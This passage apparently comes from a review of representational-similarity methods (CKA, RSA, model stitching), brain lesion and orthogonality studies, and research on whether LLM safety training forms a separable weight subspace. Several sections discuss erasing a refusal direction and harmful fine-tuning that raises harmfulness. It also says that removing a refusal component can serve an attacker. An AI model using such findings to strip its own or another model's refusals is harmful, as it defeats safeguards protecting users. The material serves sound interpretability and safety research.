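Two networks can also have a high CKA because both preserve similarities already present in the inputs. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so their activations are likely to be similar in the first layers of almost any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) created two effectively random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. On 20 images, CKA between first layers was 0.99 for these two networks, but 0.95 for the trained classifier and a version of it fine-tuned on similar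 images.

Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs predict. If K₀ holds the inner products between the inputs themselves, then

dK = K − αK₀

where α is the value that makes the remainder as small as possible. After a technical adjustment to remove negative eigenvalues, they compute CKA on the remainders. The score for the random pair fell to 0.43 and the score for the trained pair to 0.72, which reversed their order. With only 20 images, small-sample bias probably also inflated the original scores. In a larger test on the CIFAR-10 test images, however, the correction still helped. In the third and fourth blocks of the network, ordinary CKA could not distinguish any of 50 pairs of trained networks from random pairs, while the corrected version distinguished all 50. Neither version worked in deeper blocks.

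The problem is worst when researchers compare scores from different sets of inputs. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of the language model XLM-RoBERTa to judge the similarity of sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. The original model was trained on text in 100 languages, with more English than any other, and they expected the Russian version to have changed more than the English one. They computed each version's CKA on text in its fine-tuning language. The scores had a rank correlation of −0.23 with how similar each language's data was to the English data, but with the correction, the correlation was 0.72.

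A study of safety training could run into the same difficulty. CKA between the old and new models could be 0.95 on harmful prompts and 0.90 on mathematics problems even if safety training had not changed mathematics more. The harmful prompts might fall into a few obvious groups, such as questions about weapons and questions about drugs, which any version of the model would keep apart, and this would raise their CKA. Cui and colleagues consider ordinary CKA adequate for comparing networks on a single kind of data. Their correction assumes that the inputs have a linear effect on the Gram matrices, which may not be true in deep layers.

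Subtracting input similarity can't remove every confound, because two networks may use different properties of the inputs that vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built an extreme case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They tested RSA, but CKA also compares similarities between pairs of inputs, so it is open to the same objection. They trained one image classifier on normal CIFAR-10 images and others on images in which the position of a single coloured pixel revealed the class. In one version, they placed the pixels close together for classes that the normal network represented as similar.

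The network trained on that version classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and scored close to chance when it was absent, so it had learned little besides the pixel. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not match the normal network's arrangement of classes. A network that relied on a small patch in each image could also match recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

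The equivalent for safety would be two models that both refuse harmful requests, one by recognising intent and the other by recognising words such as "kill" and "bomb". These cues occur together in typical prompts, so the two models' representations of those prompts could have much the same geometry. If asked how to kill a frozen computer process, only the model that relies on words would refuse. Researchers therefore need test prompts in which the possible cues don't occur together.

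Model stitching, an alternative to CKA, feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a small trained connection and measures how well the combined network performs. But Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg note in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) that standard stitching can also make networks that rely on different cues look alike. They propose training the connection on artificial inputs that the first network cannot tell apart from real ones, which exposes cases where the second network responds to something the first ignores.

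### Tests on language models

Language models bring a further complication, because texts differ in length. Researchers often average a model's activations over all the tokens in a text, then compare two texts by the cosine between their averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this cosine depends on length even if the content is random. They model each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. Averaging leaves μ unchanged and shrinks the noise, so the averages of longer texts lie closer to μ and to one another. For texts of m and n tokens,

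expected cosine ≈ 1 / √[(1 + q/m)(1 + q/n)],  where q = σ²d/‖μ‖²

In the simulation, d was 4,096, σ was 1 and μ had length 10, so q was about 41. By the formula, two random texts of 100 tokens each have a cosine of 0.71. If one of them grows to 333 tokens, the cosine rises to 0.79.

Mitra and Kumar then re-examined the idea that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they used cosine similarity to measure how much closer each language was to Python than to the others. In four models, the ratio of solution lengths explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variation in this score. When they replaced cosine similarity with CKA in CodeLlama-7B, the share of variation explained by length and two other factors fell from 72 to 13 per cent, and the coefficient for length changed from 0.86 to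 −0.37. Whether Python looked like a hub or an outlier depended on the measure used.

This is good evidence that length distorts the cosine, but weaker evidence about Python. The formula implies that shorter texts have lower cosines, so Python's short solutions should have made it look less similar to the other languages, not more. The CKA scores have problems too. Mitra and Kumar computed them on tokens that two texts share, and report an average of 0.9997 for English sentences and their French or German translations in Mistral 7B. The sentence pairs only had to share three tokens. With ten shared tokens and 4,096 units, the approximation for random data gives 0.997, so a score this close to 1 is little evidence that the model represents the languages alike.

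Most refusal directions avoid this problem because they are differences in means at a single token position. But a study that averages over whole texts and compares short harmful requests with long mathematics problems would first need to match their lengths.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether two models with high CKA also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models from eight families, and computed CKA between pairs of models. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906).

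The models were more similar in their earlier layers. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the later ones. Untrained models had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). This fits the findings of Cui and colleagues, since an untrained network can preserve the similarities between its inputs without having learned anything about them.

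The absolute scores are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang define CKA by the ordinary formula. With 201 hard problems, 224 easy ones and 4,096 units, this formula would give both groups about 0.95 even if the data were random and independent. The small difference in group size can't explain the gap between 0.897 for hard problems and 0.830 for easy ones, and a separate measure, based on which problems are nearest neighbours in both models, also showed more agreement on hard problems. But the average of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved is uninformative, because almost any data would score highly with five samples. The comparison by answers has a similar weakness, since the number of problems in each group varied between pairs of models.

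Even so, the models often disagreed on problems where their CKA was high. If two chat models have a high CKA on harmful prompts, one may still refuse a prompt that the other complies with.

### Matching layers and comparing measures

CKA does better at finding corresponding layers in separately trained networks, the task that first made it popular. Cui and colleagues trained five image classifiers from different random starting points. Each layer of one network had its highest CKA with the corresponding layer of another. Ding and colleagues found something similar in BERT. Layer 7 of one model was closer by CKA to layer 7 of a separately trained model than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own, whereas by PWCCA it was closer to every other layer of its own model than to the other model's layer 7.

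They also compared 120 layers from ten BERT models with the layer on which a probe did best. CKA distance had a rank correlation of 0.88 or 0.91 with the loss in probe accuracy, depending on the task. The correlations were 0.86 and 0.89 for Procrustes, and 0.76 and 0.83 for PWCCA. When they deleted components instead, PWCCA had the highest correlation at 0.87, followed by Procrustes at 0.86 and CKA at 0.75.

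CKA can succeed in some of these tests and fail in others because it gives the most weight to the strongest components of the activations. Moving from one layer to another changes the activations broadly, including along those components, whereas losing one behaviour may change only a weak component. CKA is therefore better suited to showing that two layers do roughly the same job than to showing that a particular behaviour is intact.

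Because the best measure depends on the kind of change, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether differences in activations track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of networks whose training data differ in the proportion of random labels, the amount of altered data, or how reliably a cue reveals the label. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to networks in the same group than to networks from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

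The test with revealing cues comes closest to the problem of telling intent from keywords. However, the benchmark's networks are all classifiers, and none of the tests removes a single behaviour from a chat model. A researcher who wants to use CKA on safety behaviour could add such a test by erasing the refusal direction in a copy of the model, confirming that the copy no longer refuses, and computing debiased CKA between the copy and the original on the same prompts. If the score is still close to 1, an equally high score after ordinary fine-tuning can't rule out that the model has stopped refusing.

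## Evidence from brain recordings and lesions

Neuroscientists also study how far the brain separates different activities, since the same neurons often take part in several, such as planning a movement and making it. The firing rates of N recorded neurons form a vector with N entries, so neuroscientists can compare directions and subspaces much as researchers do in language models. They can also silence or destroy part of the brain and observe which abilities the animal loses. This work has produced useful tests of orthogonality, but in several cases the effects of damage to a system suggested the wrong conclusion about how it works.

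### Planning a movement and making it

Neurons in a monkey's motor cortex are already active while it waits for a signal to reach for a known target. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) asked whether this preparatory activity shares a subspace with activity during the movement. They trained two monkeys to reach for one of eight targets after a delay, and recorded 127 neurons in one and 98 in the other. They compared activity during 300 milliseconds of the delay with activity during 300 milliseconds around the start of the movement.

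Most neurons were active during both preparation and movement, so the two did not rely on separate groups of cells. But neurons that responded alike during preparation often responded differently during movement. Across all pairs of neurons, the correlation during preparation accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the correlation during movement.

Elsayed and colleagues then found the ten strongest principal components of the activity in each period and computed an alignment index. If C is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, σ₁ to σ₁₀ are its ten largest eigenvalues, and the columns of D are the ten movement components,

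A = Tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀)

The index is the preparatory variance that the movement components capture, divided by the most that any ten directions could capture. It is 0 if the movement components capture none of the preparatory variance, and 1 if they capture as much as the preparatory components do.

Unlike subspace overlap, this index gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose preparatory activity has a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along a second, while movement activity occupies the second axis and a third. The two planes share one of their two dimensions, so their subspace overlap is 0.5, but the alignment index is 0.1. Like CKA, the index can therefore be low even when there is a shared dimension, if that dimension carries little variance.

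The index was close to zero in both monkeys, but random subspaces can also have a low index. If activity varied equally in all directions across 127 neurons, two random ten-dimensional subspaces would have an expected index of 10/127, or about 0.08. Real activity is concentrated in fewer dimensions, which raises the index expected by chance. If it filled only 20 dimensions evenly, the expected index would be 0.5. Elsayed and colleagues therefore compared the measured index with 10,000 samples of random subspaces that followed the covariance of the neurons over the whole task. The measured index was lower than expected from these samples (p < 0.001), so the two subspaces were closer to orthogonal than chance would explain.

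Despite this separation, preparatory activity predicted movement activity well. Elsayed and colleagues fitted two exactly perpendicular subspaces, one with two dimensions for preparation and one with four for movement. They then used a linear formula to predict activity in the movement subspace, 100 milliseconds after the reach began, from activity in the preparatory subspace before the signal. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in one monkey and 97 per cent in the other, and it also worked for reach directions left out of the fitting. The experiment used only eight targets, but the result is hard to explain if preparation and movement are unrelated processes.

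The researchers call this arrangement "orthogonal but linked". Connections between neurons can carry a pattern from one subspace into another at right angles to it. In their simulation of this arrangement, the alignment index was 0.04, but preparation still predicted movement accurately.

A language model's representation of a request as harmful could likewise be orthogonal to its representation of the later decision to refuse and still control that decision. The monkey study did not include an intervention, so its evidence for the link is only predictive.

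Other parts of the brain separate preparation and action less cleanly. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* found that, in an eye-movement region, the main component of preparatory activity was neither parallel nor orthogonal to the main component of activity while the eyes followed a target.

### Testing against chance and against noise

A simpler test of orthogonality compares each cosine with its chance distribution. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, used it with a method for finding components of neural activity that each depend on one variable, such as the stimulus or the animal's decision. The angles between these components are informative because, unlike ordinary principal components, they need not be perpendicular. Each component has an encoding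 axis, a unit vector whose entries describe how strongly each neuron expresses that component.

For N neurons, the cosine between two random axes has a standard deviation of 1/√N, as in the earlier calculation for random directions. Kobak and colleagues counted two axes as non-orthogonal only if

|cosine| > 3.3/√N

which happens by chance about once in a thousand pairs. Their four data sets, from monkeys and rats, contained between 214 and 956 neurons, so the threshold ranged from 0.23 down to 0.11. In a language model with 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.05.

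Kobak and colleagues also required the rank correlation between the two lists of weights to exceed 0.2 in absolute value, because a few neurons with unusually large weights can produce a large cosine. For example, if one neuron out of 832 has a weight of 0.5 on both axes, it adds 0.25 to the cosine, more than twice the cosine threshold, even if the weights of the other 831 neurons are unrelated. Replacing weights with ranks limits the influence of any one neuron.

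Of 420 pairs of axes, 22 met both criteria. In ten of those pairs, both axes described the same variable, often at different times in the trial. Another nine paired a task variable with activity that was the same in every condition, and only two linked the stimulus to the decision. The researchers concluded that the brain areas mostly represent task variables independently.

The test does not support a conclusion this strong. With 832 neurons, a cosine of 0.15 is more than four standard deviations from chance, but the pair would not be counted if its rank correlation were also 0.15. Noise can also make a pair appear orthogonal by pulling its measured cosine towards zero.

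Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2022), in *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, tested the opposite null hypothesis, that two directions are the same and appear different only because of noise. Monkeys saw two gambles in turn, one on the left of a screen and one on the right, and then chose between them. The researchers analysed 929 neurons from five brain regions involved in reward to test whether each region represents a gamble's value along the same direction for both sides of the screen.

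They modelled each neuron's firing rate as

rate = b₀ + b₁ × value + b₂ × side + b₃ × value × side

where side is 1 for left and −1 for right. If b₁ and b₃ now stand for the lists of these coefficients across all neurons, the direction for value is b₁ + b₃ on the left and b₁ − b₃ on the right. The two are identical if b₃ is zero for every neuron. If b₃ is perpendicular to b₁ and half as long, their cosine is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.6.

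To estimate the effect of noise alone, Johnston and colleagues randomly resampled the trials 1,000 times and recomputed the directions each time. The noise ceiling was the typical correlation between two estimates of the same side's direction from different resamples. The correlation between the left and right directions was below this ceiling in all five regions (p < 0.001). It was also above zero in every region except the posterior cingulate cortex.

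However, their ceiling is probably too high, because resamples of the same trials share some of their noise, whereas the left and right directions come from different trials. Suppose the noise in each original estimate has the same squared length as the true vector. Resampling adds about as much noise again, so two resamples for the left side would have an expected cosine of (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. Resampled left and right vectors would reach only 1/3, even if their true directions were identical, so the test could find a difference where none exists. Splitting the left trials into two non-overlapping halves would give the correct ceiling of 1/3, because halving the number of trials doubles the squared length of the noise.

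The study's conclusion rests on a model comparison as well as on the ceiling. The comparison scored each model on data left out of the fitting. For 10 to 19 per cent of the neurons in each region, the best model was one in which the effect of value could depend on side.

Testing against both chance and the noise ceiling distinguishes four cases:

| | Not clearly below the noise ceiling | Clearly below the noise ceiling |
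|---|---|---|
| **Not clearly above chance** | Too noisy to interpret | Consistent with orthogonal directions |
| **Clearly above chance** | Consistent with the same direction | Partial overlap |

For example, suppose a refusal direction and a mathematics direction have a cosine of 0.03 in 4,096 dimensions, which is within the range of chance. The researcher then estimates each direction again from new prompts. If each new estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with the old one, the noise ceiling is about 0.9, and the true cosine is close to 0.03. If each new estimate has a cosine of only 0.04 with the old one, the ceiling is 0.04, and the true cosine could be as high as 0.75.

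### What partial overlap could be for

Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) propose in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* that partial overlap is useful. They analysed the same 929 neurons, so their finding of partial overlap is not an independent replication.

Their argument starts from the need to remember which value belongs to which side. Suppose the brain represents a left gamble of value L and a right gamble of value R as

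activity = L × v_left + R × v_right

If the two directions are identical, the activity depends only on the sum L + R. A left gamble worth 3 and a right gamble worth 1 would then produce the same activity as the reverse. If the directions differ at all, a noiseless readout can recover both values. With noise, the variance of each recovered value is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the directions. Compared with orthogonal directions, the variance is a third higher at a cosine of 0.5 and more than five times as high at 0.9.

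But orthogonal directions prevent learning about one side from transferring to the other. If another part of the brain learns to read value along v_left, its response to a gamble on the right will be ρ times as strong, where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. At a cosine of 0, it would have to learn the right side from scratch, whereas at 0.5 it would already receive half of the signal. Partial overlap can therefore allow learning to transfer without much confusion between the sides.

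The balance also depends on noise. In a version of the theory with only high and low values, Johnston and colleagues split the differences between activity patterns into a part that is the same on both sides and a part that depends on the combination of value and side. The risk of attaching a value to the wrong side depends only on the size of the second part relative to the noise. If the signals are strong, mix-ups can therefore be rare even when the two directions have a high cosine.

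In the recordings, classifiers trained to tell high from low values on one side also did better than chance on the other, about as well as the theory predicted. By contrast, the researchers found no overlap between the directions for the gamble on screen and the remembered one. In every region, the correlation between these two directions was below the noise ceiling and not significantly different from zero. Each region contributed only 124 to 255 neurons, so the analysis could have missed a small overlap.

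The evidence that overlap affects choices is weaker. In two of the three regions tested, a classifier that predicted which side had the better gamble performed worse on trials where the monkey chose the worse one. But this analysis used only 12 recording sessions, and it did not change the overlap to see whether choices changed.

If language models work in a similar way, overlap between directions for different kinds of refusal could help a model refuse new kinds of harmful request. A cosine that falls between chance and the noise ceiling doesn't necessarily mean that training failed to separate two behaviours, or that the model had too few dimensions to separate them.

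### Double dissociations

Before researchers could record from many neurons at once, much of the evidence for separate systems in the brain came from people with brain damage. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a patient can no longer do one task but can still do another. A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems because the lost task may be harder. Suppose reading rare words needs 80 per cent of some mental resource and reading common words needs 50 per cent. Damage that leaves 60 per cent will impair only the reading of rare words, even though both tasks depend on the same resource.

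In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the opposite pattern. In this example, no amount of damage to the shared resource could impair common words while sparing rare ones. Researchers therefore long regarded double dissociations as the best evidence that two abilities depend on separate systems, or modules.

Erasing a refusal direction without impairing a model's mathematical ability is a single dissociation. This result may occur because refusal depends on a separate mechanism, or just because refusal is easier to disrupt. A double dissociation would also require a component whose removal impairs mathematical ability but leaves refusal intact.

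Even that would not establish separate modules, as Plaut (1995) showed with an artificial neural network in *Double dissociation without modularity*. The network came from Plaut and Shallice's (1993) model of a reading disorder, described in *Deep dyslexia*, and learned to produce the meanings of written words. One set of connections led from spelling towards meaning, and another formed a loop that refined a rough pattern of meaning until it matched a known word. The loop had more information to use for concrete words, such as "chair", because their meanings were richer than those of abstract words, such as "truth".

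Damage to the connections from spelling mainly impaired abstract words, because the loop could often repair the concrete ones. Damage to the loop mainly impaired concrete words, which depended on it more. Plaut obtained this double dissociation although the network had no module for either type of word. Random damage to either set of connections could also produce either pattern.

A researcher who saw only the test results would probably have wrongly inferred that one system handled concrete words and another handled abstract words, even if the dissociation correctly reflected a difference in function between the two sets of connections.

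Searching through many lesions can also produce apparent double dissociations by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes them in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 random lesions, and the difference in damage between two tasks is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 23 lesions would harm the first task by at least 10 points more than the second, and about 23 would do the reverse. Publishing one lesion of each kind would make the tasks look separate.

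The same error could occur when researchers search thousands of neurons for one that affects only refusal and another that affects only mathematics. They could guard against it by choosing the neurons using one set of prompts and measuring the damage on another.

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable general method for revealing the structure of the mind, but that lesions can still count against specific theories. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, which is hard to explain with certain neural network models of reading. Researchers can test theories about language models similarly, by removing components. If a theory holds that refusal and mathematics depend on exactly the same components, one clean dissociation would refute it.

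### A microprocessor with a Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody knows exactly how a brain works, so the conclusions of a lesion study are hard to check. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely, a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

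The lesion experiment forced each of the processor's 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |
| No effect | 1,565 |

A researcher following the usual logic of lesion studies might call one of the 186 transistors that stopped just one game a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the lesion has broken. A transistor that affected only Donkey Kong among the three games tested could easily affect a fourth.

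Recording activity was no more reliable. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors did not directly control brightness. Probes in language models have the same limitation, because a property can be readable from a model's activations without being causally distinct.

How to interpret the lesion result depends on the question being asked. Someone who wanted to disable Donkey Kong and keep the other two games could remove one of these transistors, even though it has nothing specific to do with Donkey Kong. Similarly, if removing a component ends refusal and leaves mathematics and coding intact, an attacker who needs only those skills has succeeded. A developer who wants to know whether the component is dedicated to refusal needs to test many other abilities, preferably ones that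 share some operations with refusal, such as distinguishing jokes from threats, rather than arithmetic.

Jonas and Kording suggest isolating one computation at a time, for instance by making the processor repeat a single mathematical operation, so that a lesion would be easier to connect to a function. For language models, this would mean using prompts that require only recognising harm or only producing a refusal, as well as harmful requests that require both.

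### When silencing and destroying a region disagree

Even a large, repeatable lesion effect can be misleading. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted skills that animals keep after permanent damage to the same region.

In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats can still do this several days after losing their motor cortex. But when researchers injected a small amount of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five rats, their performance deteriorated sharply. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats and tested it ten days later, with no practice in between, and it performed as well as before. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*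 reports that an accidental injury during an injection prompted this comparison.

Otchy and colleagues compared the effects of destroying and silencing a brain region in zebra finches. The region, Nif, sends signals to HVC, which helps generate the bird's song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides of the brain sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. But when the researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol in five other birds, the songs soon broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. Injections slightly above Nif had no such effect, so it was unlikely that the drug had disrupted the songs by spreading to HVC.

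The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, HVC's resting activity fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day. The pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third, apart from changes no larger than ordinary drift in the recordings. HVC could therefore produce the song without Nif, but the sudden loss of input had temporarily disrupted its activity.

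Suppose an HVC neuron fires when its input exceeds 10. It receives 8 from other HVC neurons at the right point in the song and a constant 3 from Nif. If Nif falls silent, the neuron receives only 8 and does not fire, even though the constant input carried no information about the song. If the neuron's threshold then drifts down to 7, it fires at the right time again. Otchy and colleagues simulated a chain of such neurons and found that such adjustments could restore the song.

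Neuroscientists call a region permissive if other regions need its activity to function, and instructive if it supplies the content of the behaviour. On this evidence, Nif is permissive for an adult bird's song.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that if an animal recovers, the damaged region may never have been directly involved, or another region may have taken over. A permanent lesion can also make other regions degenerate. *Methods matter* gives an example of redundancy in how monkeys control their eye movements. Destroying either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. An experimenter who made only one lesion at a time might conclude that neither region was necessary.

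Interventions are still worth using despite these conflicts. Recordings alone could not have shown that the song survives without Nif, and explaining why silencing it had such a large effect took several kinds of intervention. Comparing temporary disruptions with permanent lesions reveals more than either alone, because a temporary disruption measures what happens before the rest of the system has time to adjust, while a permanent lesion measures what the system can do once it has.

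### Which lessons apply to artificial networks

Artificial networks avoid several problems that make brain lesions hard to interpret. A researcher can record every activation instead of a few hundred neurons, and running the same prompt through the same network normally gives the same activations. Removing a component involves no drug that could spread into neighbouring tissue. The researcher can also reverse the removal exactly and run the same prompt with and without it, so each prompt serves as its own control. Testing thousands of components one at a time, and many of them in pairs, is practical and helps find redundancy like that of the eye-movement regions.

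Noise ceilings are still necessary because a refusal direction depends on the sample of prompts used to estimate it. Even complete access does not guarantee a correct interpretation. Jonas and Kording had a perfect record of every transistor in a microprocessor, but their lesions still suggested functions that did not exist.

The effect that Otchy and colleagues found has a close equivalent in language models. Later layers may depend on a certain average value along a direction, even if they do not use the information it carries. Setting that value to zero would disrupt them, much as silencing Nif disrupted HVC, or as setting x to 0 ruined network B's arithmetic in the earlier two-number example. Researchers should therefore compare zeroing a component with replacing it by its average value. If only zeroing damages mathematics, the damage comes from removing the average value, and the component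 probably does not contribute to the calculation itself.

An artificial network's weights stay fixed during a test, so it does not recover overnight as HVC did. Any compensation must come from how its later layers already respond to altered activations. A researcher can imitate recovery by training the damaged network briefly, but if it gets better at mathematics, it might have readjusted its later layers or learned mathematics again. Otchy and colleagues resolved the same ambiguity by preventing practice. The equivalent would be to train the damaged network on text without mathematics and then test whether its mathematical ability has returned.

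A behaviour can also return without its original mechanism. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC in songbirds. The birds' songs deteriorated for 30 to 90 days and eventually became very similar to the originals, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal. If a language model loses its refusals and regains them through further training, the new refusals may likewise depend on different directions. A detector built around the old refusal direction could then fail even though the refusal rate looks normal.

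## Overlap between safety training and other training in the weights

A training update is the difference between a model's weights before and after training. Several methods for protecting refusals assume that safety training changes the weights within a subspace of its own, which developers can keep later updates out of. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no such subspace. Yet other researchers have built training methods on the idea that safety and capability can be kept apart, and many of these methods work.

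### The search for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues derived candidate subspaces from two kinds of update. The first, the alignment update, is the difference between a base model, trained only to predict text, and its developer's chat version. It reflects training in helpfulness and instruction-following as well as safety. To capture safety more directly, they obtained the second by training base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They then trained the chat and safety-tuned models further on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers, or on a mixture that was 20 per cent unsafe.

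A singular value decomposition ranks the output directions of an update by how much the weights changed along them. The k leading directions, written as the columns of a matrix U, span the candidate safety subspace. Any later update Δ splits into two parts:

inside = UUᵀΔ,  outside = Δ − UUᵀΔ

One control used k directions picked at random from the same decomposition. The other used the leading directions of a random matrix.

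In the first experiment, the researchers kept only the part of each later update that lay inside the subspace. They measured mathematics accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The share of the update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to k. This share was about the same for the candidate subspace and both controls, whether the training data was mathematics or harmful answers. Updates from harmful training therefore did not concentrate in the leading alignment directions.

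However, changes along those directions affected behaviour more than the controls did. In Llama 2 7B, mathematics training raised accuracy from 20 to 30 per cent, and harmful training raised harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the leading quarter of the directions gave an accuracy of 24 per cent and a harmfulness of 2.34, compared with 23 per cent and 1.91 for both controls. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally.

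The scores do not quite support the word "equally". The table shows the share of each training effect that remained when a quarter of the directions were kept, averaged across the five aligned models.

| Directions kept | Mathematics gain | Harmfulness increase |
|---|---|---|
| Leading directions of the alignment update | 29% | 37% |
| Random directions from the same update | 19% | 17% |
| Leading directions of a random matrix | 20% | 13% |

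The leading directions had an advantage of about 10 percentage points for mathematics and at least 20 for harmfulness. The larger advantage for harmfulness could be a faint sign of specificity, but the mathematics figures are imprecise. Accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B rose by only 7 points in total, so rounding to the nearest point matters.

The second experiment used the mixture with 20 per cent unsafe answers and tested whether removing the inside part would reduce harmfulness while preserving mathematical accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues report that both fell together. Removing leading alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, but did not reduce harmfulness any faster. The tabulated scores are harder to interpret, because the captions describe keeping the inside part and both scores rise with the number of directions. On either reading, the two effects were not cleanly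 separated. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the mixture raised accuracy from 61 to 73 per cent and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. At the halfway setting for the leading directions, accuracy was 65 per cent and harmfulness was 1.69, which correspond to about a third of the accuracy gain and two fifths of the increase in harmfulness.

In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took enough leading directions to account for a chosen share of its squared length. They then computed the subspace overlap for each pair and compared it with the chance value, which is the larger subspace's dimension divided by d. Every pair overlapped more than chance. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In the safety-tuned models, the mathematics and safety-tuning updates overlapped most. The researchers had expected the safety-tuning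 and harmful updates to overlap most if a safety subspace existed, because training that creates refusals and training that destroys them would both change it.

In the last experiment, the researchers gave the models 5,000 prompts each from a mathematics collection, BeaverTails and ToxiGen (a set of statements about social groups). They recorded the activation in every layer at the last generated token and computed the overlap between the leading subspaces for each pair of prompt sets. The subspaces for mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than chance, and in some models they overlapped more than the subspaces for the two harmful sets did with each other.

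The weight experiments gave the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had safety-tuned by preference training. Tests on ten individual layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B found none that separated safety from mathematics. In two Qwen models, projection barely changed general knowledge scores or refusals of harmless prompts, so a general breakdown of the models does not explain the results.

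### What large directions can hide

These experiments look for safety among the directions in which the weights or activations vary most, so they could miss a small safety component. Suppose two updates each have 100 leading directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, and they share one direction but are otherwise unrelated. Their overlap would be about 0.034, compared with 0.024 by chance. That difference would be hard to detect given the overlaps of 0.10 to 0.22 that *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* found between updates from different texts. A shared direction too weak to rank among the leading 100 would not add to the measured overlap.

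Overlap above chance does not establish a shared function either. The mathematics and harmful updates began from the same model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update came from a developer's much longer and more varied training. This could make the first two overlap more, regardless of what the model learned. Mathematics training also took 625 steps and harmful training only 125, both with 32 examples per step, so the harmful update may give a noisier estimate of its main directions. Researchers could estimate a noise ceiling by training the same model twice on separate sets of harmful answers and measuring how much the two updates overlap.

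Ponkshe and colleagues also reversed the alignment update before comparing it with harmful training, but this did not affect the score because subspace overlap ignores sign. A signed cosine could have shown whether harmful training undoes part of the alignment update.

The safety-tuned models are also a weak test because they were not very safe. Safety tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the released chat model scored 1.74. An update that teaches so little refusal may not have a refusal component large enough to detect.

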